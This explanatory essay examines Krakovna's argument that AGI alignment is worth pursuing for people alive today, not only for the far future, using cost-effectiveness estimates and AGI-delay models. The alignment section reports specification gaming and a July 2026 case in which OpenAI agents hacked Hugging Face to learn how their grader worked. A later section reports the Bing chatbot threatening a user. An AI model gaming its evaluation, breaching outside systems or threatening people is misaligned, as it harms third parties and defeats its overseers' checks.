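# Krakovna's "Near-term motivation for AGI alignment" and the case for alignment without longtermism

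## Krakovna's post and the question it answers

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, published the short blog post *Near-term motivation for AGI alignment* on 9 March 2023. It discusses the reasons for trying to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. People usually thought this work was meant to protect the very long future, meaning everyone who might live over the coming thousands or millions of years. Krakovna argued that people can see a reason for the work without caring about those future generations, because advanced AI also endangers people who are alive now. This raises the question of how much of the case for the research remains without the far future.

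### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. By 2022 neural networks had reached human level in particular games, such as StarCraft 2 and Diplomacy, a much narrower achievement than AGI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes AGI as AI whose reasoning, memory and planning carry over from one domain to another well enough to match people on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

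Alignment is the work of making AI systems try to do what people want and not knowingly act against their interests. This is harder than it sounds because what people ask for can differ from what they want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found his food and drink turning to metal. It also describes a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies someone else's. AI systems now do similar things on a larger scale. Krakovna recounts that in July 2026, a thousand of OpenAI's internal agents coordinated on an improvised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the grader in their evaluation worked.

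*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which could be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This leaves open whose values the system should follow, but the choice hardly matters for Krakovna's purposes, because almost any of these entities would want the system not to kill everyone.

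An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. By this definition, a war that killed half the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if it killed few people.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the main one. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) compares humanity to "an imprudent teenager". A teenager's big decisions, such as what to study, matter mostly because of how they affect the following decades, and very little because of how enjoyable they make the next few months. The paper's main thesis is that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future.

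### How alignment became a longtermist cause

The longtermist argument for alignment research is short. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* starts by noting that life originating on Earth might last for millions of years and include many times more beings than exist now. If those beings matter morally, it matters enormously that the future goes well, and preventing extinction is an obvious place to begin. The essay adds that this work seems highly leveraged and urgent, and concludes that it should have a prominent place among longtermist projects. Misaligned AGI is one possible cause of extinction, so the same reasoning supports alignment research.

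The term "existential risk" also links alignment to the long term. An existential catastrophe is usually defined as extinction or any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Anyone who describes alignment as work on existential risk therefore refers to the long term, whether or not they are a longtermist. But extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and Krakovna's argument focuses on that harm.

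Timing must have mattered too. When AGI seemed a century or more away, its victims would have been people not yet born, so only those who cared about future generations had much reason to worry. Once AGI is expected within the lifetimes of people alive today, others have reason to worry too, without any change in their ethics.

The label is still in use. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes narratives that treat AGI as humanity's most urgent question, ahead of democratic governance, planetary boundaries and corporate accountability. Its examples include the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to safety research focused on alignment, and the UK's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropic funders jointly support. But a person could accept the reason AlgorithmWatch quotes from the Alignment Project, that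 today's methods for controlling AI "are likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow", without considering distant generations.

In arguments about AI ethics, "near-term" often refers to bias, discrimination and inequality caused by systems already in use, while "long-term" refers to losing control of much more capable systems. Krakovna's title uses "near-term" for a risk from AGI, referring to when the people harmed would be alive.

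### The author and the post

Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce technological risks to humanity, and also posts on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment writing appears. Most of Krakovna's posts there from late 2018 to early 2025 are technical, on subjects such as how to stop an AI system causing side effects, or why a trained agent might seek power. A few concern the way people argue about AI risk. In August 2022 Krakovna reported the DeepMind alignment team's opinions of the arguments for "AGI ruin", and a year later urged people who discuss AI risks to talk about capabilities rather than intelligence. The near-term post belongs with this smaller group, but it appeared on Krakovna's own blog and was not on the list of Krakovna's LessWrong posts as of 2025.

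The post is a personal statement, not a DeepMind document. The interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn* also opens with a notice that the views in it are personal and do not represent the company's. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the company's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They list Krakovna as a core contributor and write that AGI promises transformative benefits and also presents significant risks.

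Krakovna opens the post by acknowledging that people usually class work on AGI alignment as longtermist, or motivated by "preserving humanity's long-term potential". Krakovna agrees that this "was the primary motivation for this work" at an earlier time. The title offers another motivation, which could supplement or replace the longtermist one.

Twelve days later, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarized the post in *Bing Chat, AI labs on safety, and pausing Future Matters* as "you don't have to be a longtermist to care about AI alignment". *Future Matters* was a monthly newsletter about longtermism and existential risk, so its writers were longtermists, or at least wrote for them.

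The rest of that issue shows what else was happening that month. OpenAI had just announced GPT-4. Microsoft had put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and in one exchange the chatbot found a user's tweets about it and threatened revenge. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger called it "blatantly, aggressively misaligned". The incident made it harder to think of alignment as a problem for later centuries, but it was weak evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that the chatbot was acting out stories and characters from its training text and had not developed dangerous goals. He was worried instead that companies were racing to release systems they barely understood.

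### The argument in steps

The near-term case, as a reconstruction and not in Krakovna's words, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI may well arrive within the lifetimes of people who are alive today.
2. If it arrives before anyone knows how to align it, there is a real chance that it kills those people or permanently takes control from them.
3. Alignment research done now can make that outcome less likely.
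4. Preventing the death or ruin of people alive today is worth a great deal, whatever one thinks about people who do not exist yet.
5. Therefore there is good reason to do or support alignment research now, and this reason does not depend on the value of the far future.

AISafety.info's *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term future?* makes much the same argument. It says that surveys consistently put the chance of general AI before 2060 above 50%, which is within the expected lifetimes of most people alive today. In one survey from the period, cited in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, researchers who publish at two leading machine learning conferences gave a median date of 2059 for AI outperforming humans at all tasks, though their answers shifted with the phrasing of the question. Forecasters have since moved their dates much closer.

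*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* gives a reason to expect such a system to be dangerous, which is that the capabilities of neural networks are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of how they work. If that continues, developers will build AGIs that match people on many important tasks but will be unable to verify that the systems will behave as intended. This is a good reason to worry, but a system nobody can check might still turn out to be harmless. The near-term case also needs some estimate of the probability of harm, which this argument does not provide.

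AISafety.info leaves out the premise about research, and concludes only that anyone concerned with their own future "has reason to be interested". That is weaker than a reason to work on the problem, since people can be interested in a problem they have no way to help solve. How much research can help depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic, a safety-focused AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, professed deep uncertainty about that in the same month as Krakovna's post. As van der Merwe and Stafforini summarise its position, aligning very powerful systems could be fairly easy, could take an enormous scientific effort, or could be effectively impossible. Extra research does the most good in the middle case. If the problem is easy, the work adds little, and if it is impossible, the main benefit is finding that out early enough to slow down.

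The moral premise is the least demanding of the four, and people had built arguments on it before Krakovna did.

### Enough for what?

Anyone who gives the premises some credence has some near-term reason to want alignment research done. The more interesting claim is that this reason is enough without help from the far future, which depends largely on what it is supposed to be enough for. It might be enough to make a person care about alignment, which is all that the line in *Future Matters* attributes to Krakovna. It might be enough to justify spending a career or public money on it. Or it might be enough to put alignment ahead of every other way of helping people alive today, such as preventing pandemics or treating diseases that are cheap to cure. The four premises alone cannot establish that ranking, because they don't compare alignment with the alternatives.

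The word "motivation" also blurs the difference between what justifies the work and what drives a person to do it. An AI safety researcher who posts as AISafetyIsNotLongtermist described this difference in comments under the essay *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. The work seemed "overwhelmingly sensible" to the researcher from a longtermist perspective, and would have been worth doing for that reason alone, but the thought of dying young fed better into their "motivation system". For someone who holds both views, the near-term case changes how the work feels without changing its justification.

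### Pascal's mugging and the question of persuasion

Longtermist arguments for alignment also invite the objection that they are a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability moves someone to act because the claimed stakes are enormous. In the story, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You don't believe the promise, but if you choose by expected value, you multiply the size of the reward by the chance that the stranger is honest. The stranger can always name a bigger reward, and AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains that a promise 10^100 times larger is harder to believe, but not 10^100 times harder. Once the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

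Some versions of longtermism do take this form. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mocks the idea that, because the long-term future affects septillions of beings, a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving it must be the most important thing a person could be doing. A septillion is 10^24 and a sextillion is 10^21, so the chance is worth a thousand beings in expectation for each septillion at stake. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today are counted, a one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving them all is worth less than a hundred-billionth of one life, so the argument fails. But at a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected number of lives saved is eight million.

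The near-term case gives up the astronomical stakes, so it has to rest on a probability that people would take seriously in other parts of life. This makes it much harder to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging. It also makes it easier to refute, because a critic only has to show that the chance of disaster is minute. AISafety.info maintains that most arguments for reducing AI risk were never muggings, since they don't generally ask people to overlook how unlikely a disaster is because of how bad it would be.

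The claim that the near-term case also persuades more people is about audiences, and it could be false even if the argument is sound. Seth Herd asserted it in August 2024, in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, finding it obvious from talking to people and from watching politics and business that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away. A Monmouth poll from early 2023 fits the general idea. It found 55% of Americans worried that AI posed an existential risk, and few of them can have reached that view through longtermist philosophy. But Herd's twenty years is a problem for the near-term case as it stood when Krakovna wrote. The expert survey's median date for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks was 2059, thirty-six years away, and by Herd's measure a danger that distant would have moved hardly anyone.

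## The view that concern for people alive today is enough

In the year before Krakovna's post, several writers urged the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, to stop basing the case for AI safety on the far future. They argued that concern for people alive today was enough to justify almost everything longtermists were doing about AI.

### The case made in 2022

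Neel Nanda, who worked full-time on AI safety and had just joined Anthropic, made the argument in February 2022 in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. The argument rests on the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime and a biological catastrophe at least a 0.1% chance. It requires only that 1% for AI, though Nanda's own estimate was 10–20%.

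Nanda doubted total utilitarianism, under which creating a happy person is as good as giving the same happiness to someone who already exists. Nanda also cared more about people alive now than about distant generations. These are large disagreements with many longtermists, but Nanda saw "basically no important implications for my actions". The claims about AI are already strange, and adding a controversial moral theory only gives listeners another reason to reject the argument.

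Nanda also conceded that the moral claims about future people may become much more important for anyone who rejects the probabilities. He added that someone could accept the probabilities and still reasonably think that global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem.

The blogger Scott Alexander put the case more bluntly in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander wrote that, for readers under about 50, this means "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". Yet many people in the movement started discussions by asking others to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

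Alexander thought longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would rarely disagree in practice, and had to invent a case where they did. In that case, you can either rescue a billion people from poverty for certain, or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that kills ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only living people is indifferent. A longtermist chooses the chance to prevent the war, because the war would also prevent all later generations from existing. But nobody can rescue a billion people from poverty for certain. The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Alexander that any such agreement between longtermists and short-termists is fragile.

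The journalist Matthew Yglesias separated facts from values most clearly, in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022). In his example, someone working on malaria nets discovers a new parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today. That person would need to convince others that the parasite is real, but nobody would need to adopt the philosophy that led the discoverer to study malaria. Yglesias thinks the same is true of AI, where the claim that it may soon kill everyone is very controversial, but adding that people should try to prevent this does not make it more controversial.

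Yglesias also described a case in which counting future people leads to a conclusion most people find odd. In it, killing half of humanity would cut the risk of extinction from climate change from 0.001% to 0.0001%, and some longtermist reasoning favours the killing. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the killing saves 72,000 lives in expectation but kills four billion people, so the near-term case avoids this conclusion without a special rule against it.

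### AI compared with other causes of death

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, tries to make the danger personal by estimating a 23-year-old UK man's risk of death from AI and from other causes over the next 30 years. It multiplies the probability that AGI arrives in each year, taken from Cotra's report, by 7.9%, the chance of existential catastrophe given AGI, taken from a report by Joseph Carlsmith. The chance of dying from anything else comes from British actuarial tables.

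This gives the man a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI within 30 years and a 5.3% chance of dying from other causes. If he does die in that time, the probability that AI is the reason is 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%. No other single cause accounts for more than a quarter of the 5.3%, so AI is by far the most likely cause.

The AI figure could fall by more than half and still exceed that of any ordinary cause of early death. If it were ten times too high, however, AI's share of early deaths would drop to about 7%, and a common disease could easily exceed that. Carlsmith's estimate also includes catastrophes in which people permanently lose control but survive, so using it as a chance of death overstates the danger. The essay originally treated nuclear war and pandemics as negligible, an assumption Krakovna later called suspect.

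The author didn't think these numbers gave anyone a selfish reason to work on AI safety, since one person's effect on the risk is "miniscule". They also doubted that AI safety was obviously the top priority if only existing people count. They thought it probably would be for someone who valued the long-term future two to ten times as much as the present, which is far less than longtermists usually claim.

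### What a saved life costs

Reducing extinction risk can be compared with other good causes by the cost per life saved. A $1 billion programme that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.99%, would have a one-in-10,000 chance of saving everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save 820,000 lives in expectation (8.2 billion × 0.0001), at about $1,220 each.

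GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates that the average cost per life saved by grants it made from 2022 to 2024 ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. The imaginary AI programme would save a life for less than any of these.

The AI programme's advantage over GiveWell's charities shrinks if we count years of life rather than lives. GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years, whereas the average person alive today has perhaps 32 years left. By this measure, the AI programme costs about $38 per year of life, roughly half as much as GiveWell's charities, which cost about $58 to $92.

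Changing the other inputs gives these results:

| Change to the example | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| None | $1,220 |
| The programme costs $2 billion | $2,440 |
| Only half of today's population is still alive to be saved | $2,440 |
| The risk falls by 0.1 percentage points | $122 |
| The risk falls by 0.001 percentage points | $12,200 |
| The risk falls by 0.0001 percentage points | $122,000 |

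The result depends mostly on how much the spending reduces the risk. A funder knows how much it is spending, and the population figure can hardly be off by more than a factor of two, but the estimated risk reduction could be off by a factor of a thousand. To save as many lives as it would through GiveWell's charities, $1 billion has to lower the risk by between 0.0022 and 0.0035 percentage points.

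The size of the original risk also matters, although it doesn't appear in the calculation. A programme that removes one thousandth of the risk reduces it by 0.01 percentage points if the risk is 10%, as in the example. If the risk is 1%, Nanda's minimum probability, the same programme reduces it by only 0.001 points and costs $12,200 per life saved, which is more than malaria nets cost.

### Two formal estimates

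Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024) that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than the US government does, even if future generations don't matter at all.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chances over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. Shulman and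 Thornley put this at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, which they expect to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They price those lives using the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.

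The paper discounts that sum by 7% a year, as if the government paid everything now and got the benefit only after ten years. This leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which the paper treats as more realistic, the benefits are over five times the costs. A higher value of life and a lower discount rate raise the ratio to over 20.

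On the cautious assumptions, the measures are only narrowly worth their cost, and they would not be worth it if they lowered the risk by only 0.05 points. But most of the money is for pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, and on the same figures, that spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by about 0.002 points, counting only Americans alive today. Governments should find this persuasive, since they already spend millions of dollars to prevent one road death.

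Passing the government's test is much easier than beating the best charities. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives worldwide, so spending $400 billion to do so would cost up to $80,000 per life. Even $80,000 is low by the standards of American road safety, but it is more than ten times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life.

Gregory Lewis had reached a similar conclusion in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the value of preventing extinction doesn't include the lives of the generations it makes possible. Lewis counted 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years of life. The model assumes a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and a project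 that costs $1 billion a year and removes one hundredth of that risk. The average result is $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

Lewis called this a good buy compared with extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but worse than the best global health charities. The figure is about 250 times the $38 in the worked example, mostly because Lewis assumed a billion dollars would reduce the risk by roughly a hundredth as much. But Lewis's 2018 model covered extinction from any cause. Someone who expects a 10% risk from AI within 20 years would multiply the yearly risk by 50, and if a billion dollars still removed a hundredth of it, the cost would fall to about $184 per year of life. This is still more than malaria nets cost, but no longer by much.

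Economic models of willingness to pay can give much larger sums. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk. This model includes the discounted consumption of future people, so it isn't purely a near-term case. The sum is also for eliminating the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do.

### Does the money lower the risk?

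All these estimates depend on how much a given sum lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that. GiveWell can draw on many high-quality studies of malaria medicine, but still warns that its cost estimates "should not be taken literally". Researchers can't run trials of ways to prevent human extinction. If AI never kills everyone, it will be hard to tell whether alignment research prevented it or the danger was never real.

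Alexander and Lewis both favour work on existential risk, but their guesses about what it costs to reduce that risk differ by a factor of more than 25. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. He thought that $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do "much better" than one in a million. In Lewis's model, a one-in-a-million reduction costs about $770 million.

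Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, such as who wins the next election. They claim that their measures would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. The thought experiment makes the estimate easier to picture but gives no independent reason to believe it.

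A better reply is to ask how small the effect could be before the money would do more good elsewhere. The $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment-focused safety research could have saved about 75,000 lives at $4,500 each. To save as many lives in expectation, the research must have lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 110,000. If you think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the research only needs to have removed about a ten-thousandth of that risk. That seems plausible to me, but only because I would be surprised if hundreds of researchers had achieved less.

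That belief is wrong if alignment is impossible or the work backfires. Some people in the field doubt that everything called safety research lowers the risk. Research that makes AI systems more useful could also bring dangerous ones sooner.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made his own rough estimates and, as *Future Matters* reported in September 2022, found that work on existential risk was not clearly more cost-effective than standard global health charities. Yglesias answered that ranking causes is "a little bit fake". He argued that extra effort on AI soon stops helping, because a columnist who wrote about it every day would only bore people. He had also never seen anyone say they were $75 million short of a plan that would probably avert extinction. This is a good reason not to take money away from malaria nets, but if nobody has such a plan, it's also a reason to doubt that the next billion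 dollars would buy much safety.

### How small a probability is too small?

An argument that counts only the eight billion people alive today still multiplies a huge number by a small chance, so it is still open to the charge of Pascal's mugging. Lewis suggested in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023) that this charge shouldn't worry anyone when the probability is at least one in a million.

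People already take precautions against unlikely disasters, which supports this view. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots train for engine failures and passengers are glad they do. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of a collision is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Nanda similarly argued that people expect bridges and planes to be much more than 99.9% safe, whether or not they believe in maximising expected value.

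A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is far above Lewis's threshold, but the chance that a particular contribution prevents the catastrophe is much smaller. The billion-dollar programme has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing it. If a research career costs $10 million, the programme pays for 100 careers, each with a one-in-a-million chance. A $1,000 donation has a one-in-ten-billion chance, which Lewis would consider small enough to worry about.

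Lewis answers that almost any sensible precaution looks pointless if you divide it into small enough parts. Crossing the road once without looking adds a risk of serious injury of perhaps eight in a million, but doing so every day for a lifetime is very dangerous. So the probability only needs to exceed one in a million on some reasonable way of dividing up the effort. This seems right, since otherwise nobody should bother to vote in a large election or inspect one bolt on an aeroplane.

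The donor might still prefer malaria nets, because $1,000 spent on them has roughly a one-in-five chance of saving a life, while the same money given to the AI programme will almost certainly save nobody. A person who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone can choose the nets without calling the AI donation a case of Pascal's mugging.

The evidence behind a probability also matters. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in a comment that *Future Matters* summarised, argued that even chances below one in a million should count when they are firmly grounded in evidence, like the chance of casting the deciding vote. The chance that a research programme prevents extinction has no such grounding. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can reason tolerably well about chances of one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. The example programme's one in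 10,000 chance is at the edge of what people can reason about tolerably well, and the figure was itself an assumption.

### What funders did

Funders differed in whether they used the label "longtermism". In the summer of 2022, around the time Yglesias questioned the word, Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can announced a Longtermism Fund. That October, Founders Pledge announced a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in a post that linked to Alexander's essay. The second fund's name doesn't refer to the far future, but this is only weak evidence that its backers had adopted the near-term case, because longtermists also want to prevent global catastrophes.

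## The view that the long-term future still changes what to do

William MacAskill, who helped develop longtermism, answered Alexander in the comments under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He doubted that longtermists and those who consider only people alive today support the same work. Even if they do now, he wrote, their agreement is "a very fragile state of affairs", because it could end as more money goes into work on existential risk or as the evidence changes.

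The best AI safety projects may save lives more cheaply than malaria nets do, but as funders run out of good projects, each extra dollar achieves less. At some point, a donor who counts only people alive today should switch to malaria nets, while a longtermist should keep funding safety.

MacAskill therefore wanted people to promote what they fundamentally believe, not just a means to it. A campaigner who cares about animals but tells people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to switch from beef to chicken, which kills many more animals for the same amount of meat. Similarly, someone who takes up alignment because AI may soon kill them has little reason to continue if AI progress slows for a decade. A longtermist in that position would look for the next-best way to protect the future.

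One commenter in the thread replied that starting with longtermism only makes recruitment harder, and thought that very few people who accept the danger choose another problem because they don't value future generations. That may be true of recruitment, but MacAskill was also worried about what the recruits would do later. He accepted much of the near-term case, and thought a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

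### Which message works better

MacAskill also questioned whether existential risk is more persuasive than longtermism, citing tests in which the educated public reacted about equally well to both. One of the three most popular messages was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". Another was that the yearly risk from any one threat may be small, but the chance that your children or grandchildren will face one is uncomfortably high. When the researchers asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last.

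Another commenter pointed out that two of the three winning messages were mostly about risk, which seems to support Alexander more. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that ran the tests MacAskill cited, published new ones in November 2024 that also favour Alexander. Longtermism did consistently worse than the alternatives, while people quite liked the idea of reducing global catastrophic risks. They generally preferred specific causes, such as AI safety, to broad philosophies.

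However, people may like a phrase without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. This is a problem for Krakovna's argument as well as MacAskill's, since a warning that AI may kill you is still a warning about extinction.

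The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agreed with Alexander that existential risk gets more attention from newcomers, but worried that people who are already convinced can burn out or become fatalistic. He thought they needed longtermism's hopeful visions to stay cheerful. He suspected that many members of the public would also respond better to hope than to alarm. For example, a Christian who expects to go to heaven may not be very frightened of extinction, but might care that a long future would contain more souls to save. Miller called this a hunch worth testing.

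### What a year's delay costs

The largest practical disagreement is about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster progress. Slowing AI down gives researchers more time to make it safe, but it also postpones the benefits, which might include cures for most diseases and for ageing itself. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion alive. If aligned AGI would prevent nearly all these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in almost that many avoidable deaths.

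On a person-affecting view, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by roughly the share of people who die in a year. The exact figure is somewhat lower, because some of those people would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. Suppose launching AGI today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Of the 62 million people who die during the delay, about 50 million would, in expectation, have survived an immediate launch. To offset those deaths, the delay has to save 50 million of the 8.14 billion people who remain, which requires cutting the risk by 0.61 percentage points.

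The table starts from the same 20% risk and shows how many more of today's people would survive, on average, if the world waited. It assumes that 650 million people alive today, about 8%, would die during a ten-year delay.

| Fall in risk per year of delay | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 33 million fewer survivors | 370 million fewer survivors |
| 1 percentage point | 32 million more | 235 million more |
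| 2 percentage points | 113 million more | 990 million more |

A longtermist would choose to wait in all six cases. If extinction is a hundred times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents all later generations, a year's delay only has to lower the risk by about 0.006 percentage points to be worthwhile. So the two views disagree only when safety research is making slow progress.

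The threshold also depends on how much AGI would improve medicine. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, delay would lead to a tenth as many preventable deaths, and the threshold would drop to about 0.06 points. The threshold is also much lower for a young person thinking only of their own survival. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, so they lose very little by waiting.

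### Does the rule lead to extinction?

In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that a policy of slowing down only when each year of delay removes more than 1% of risk would probably end in extinction. Following it consistently means accepting a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for faster progress. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a threshold of 0.76%, it is about 47%.

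Habryka thought it unreasonable not to care about future people, and argued that the choice of ethics matters a great deal. If only people alive today count, and AGI would otherwise take more than 50 years, most of them will die of old age first, so they should prefer to rush even at nearly a 50% risk of extinction. Habryka put the actual risk from deploying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) well above 50%. He therefore guessed that the current rush would be foolish even for someone who cared only about people alive today, but he thought the case for slowing down would be much weaker on that view.

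Another commenter asked why such a person wouldn't fund research on ageing instead. The AI industry was spending around $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research received less than $10 billion. Habryka replied that people are not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand, so investment in AGI would probably cure ageing sooner.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disagreed with Habryka about what the rule implies. He argued that people who want to live for a thousand years shouldn't keep taking gambles that will probably kill them. He also expected AI to be the only large gamble of this kind. This seems right, because the rule allows much less risk once AGI has lowered the death rate. If AGI cut the rate to 0.07% a year, only 0.07% of people would die during another year of waiting, so people should refuse almost any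 further risk.

Greenblatt thought that even someone who counts only the living should probably support a delay of about ten years before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability. During that time, people could use AIs no more capable than top human experts, under tight control, to do safety research and perhaps to reduce deaths. Counting only the living also supports spending heavily on safety, since much of that work needn't delay anything, but it does not support the much longer pauses that some campaigners want. Greenblatt saw only about a 7% chance that the world would do even as much as this view recommends. If that estimate is right, people who disagree about the far future can work toward the same changes for a long time, much as Alexander had claimed.

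### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the trade-off in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He deliberately counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that if a launch succeeds they will stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, or whenever x is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

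A more realistic version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for the longest average life:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
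| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research achieves little during the wait and very fast research is soon finished.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But most people die in old age, so the current rate is only 0.76%, as Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. The model therefore makes the next few years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are.

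The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and Bostrom's figures of 0.025 for m₀ and 0.0007 for m₁ give a launch at 19% risk. Starting from 20%, that takes eight months. If m₀ is today's death rate instead, the launch should wait until the risk is down to 6%, which takes 11 years. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. It would be perhaps ten years, which is close to Greenblatt's figure.

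Other assumptions can also change the answer. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. In the model, the best choice is then to launch at once. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off favors a shorter wait. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little would want to wait much longer. Bostrom suspects people think this only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

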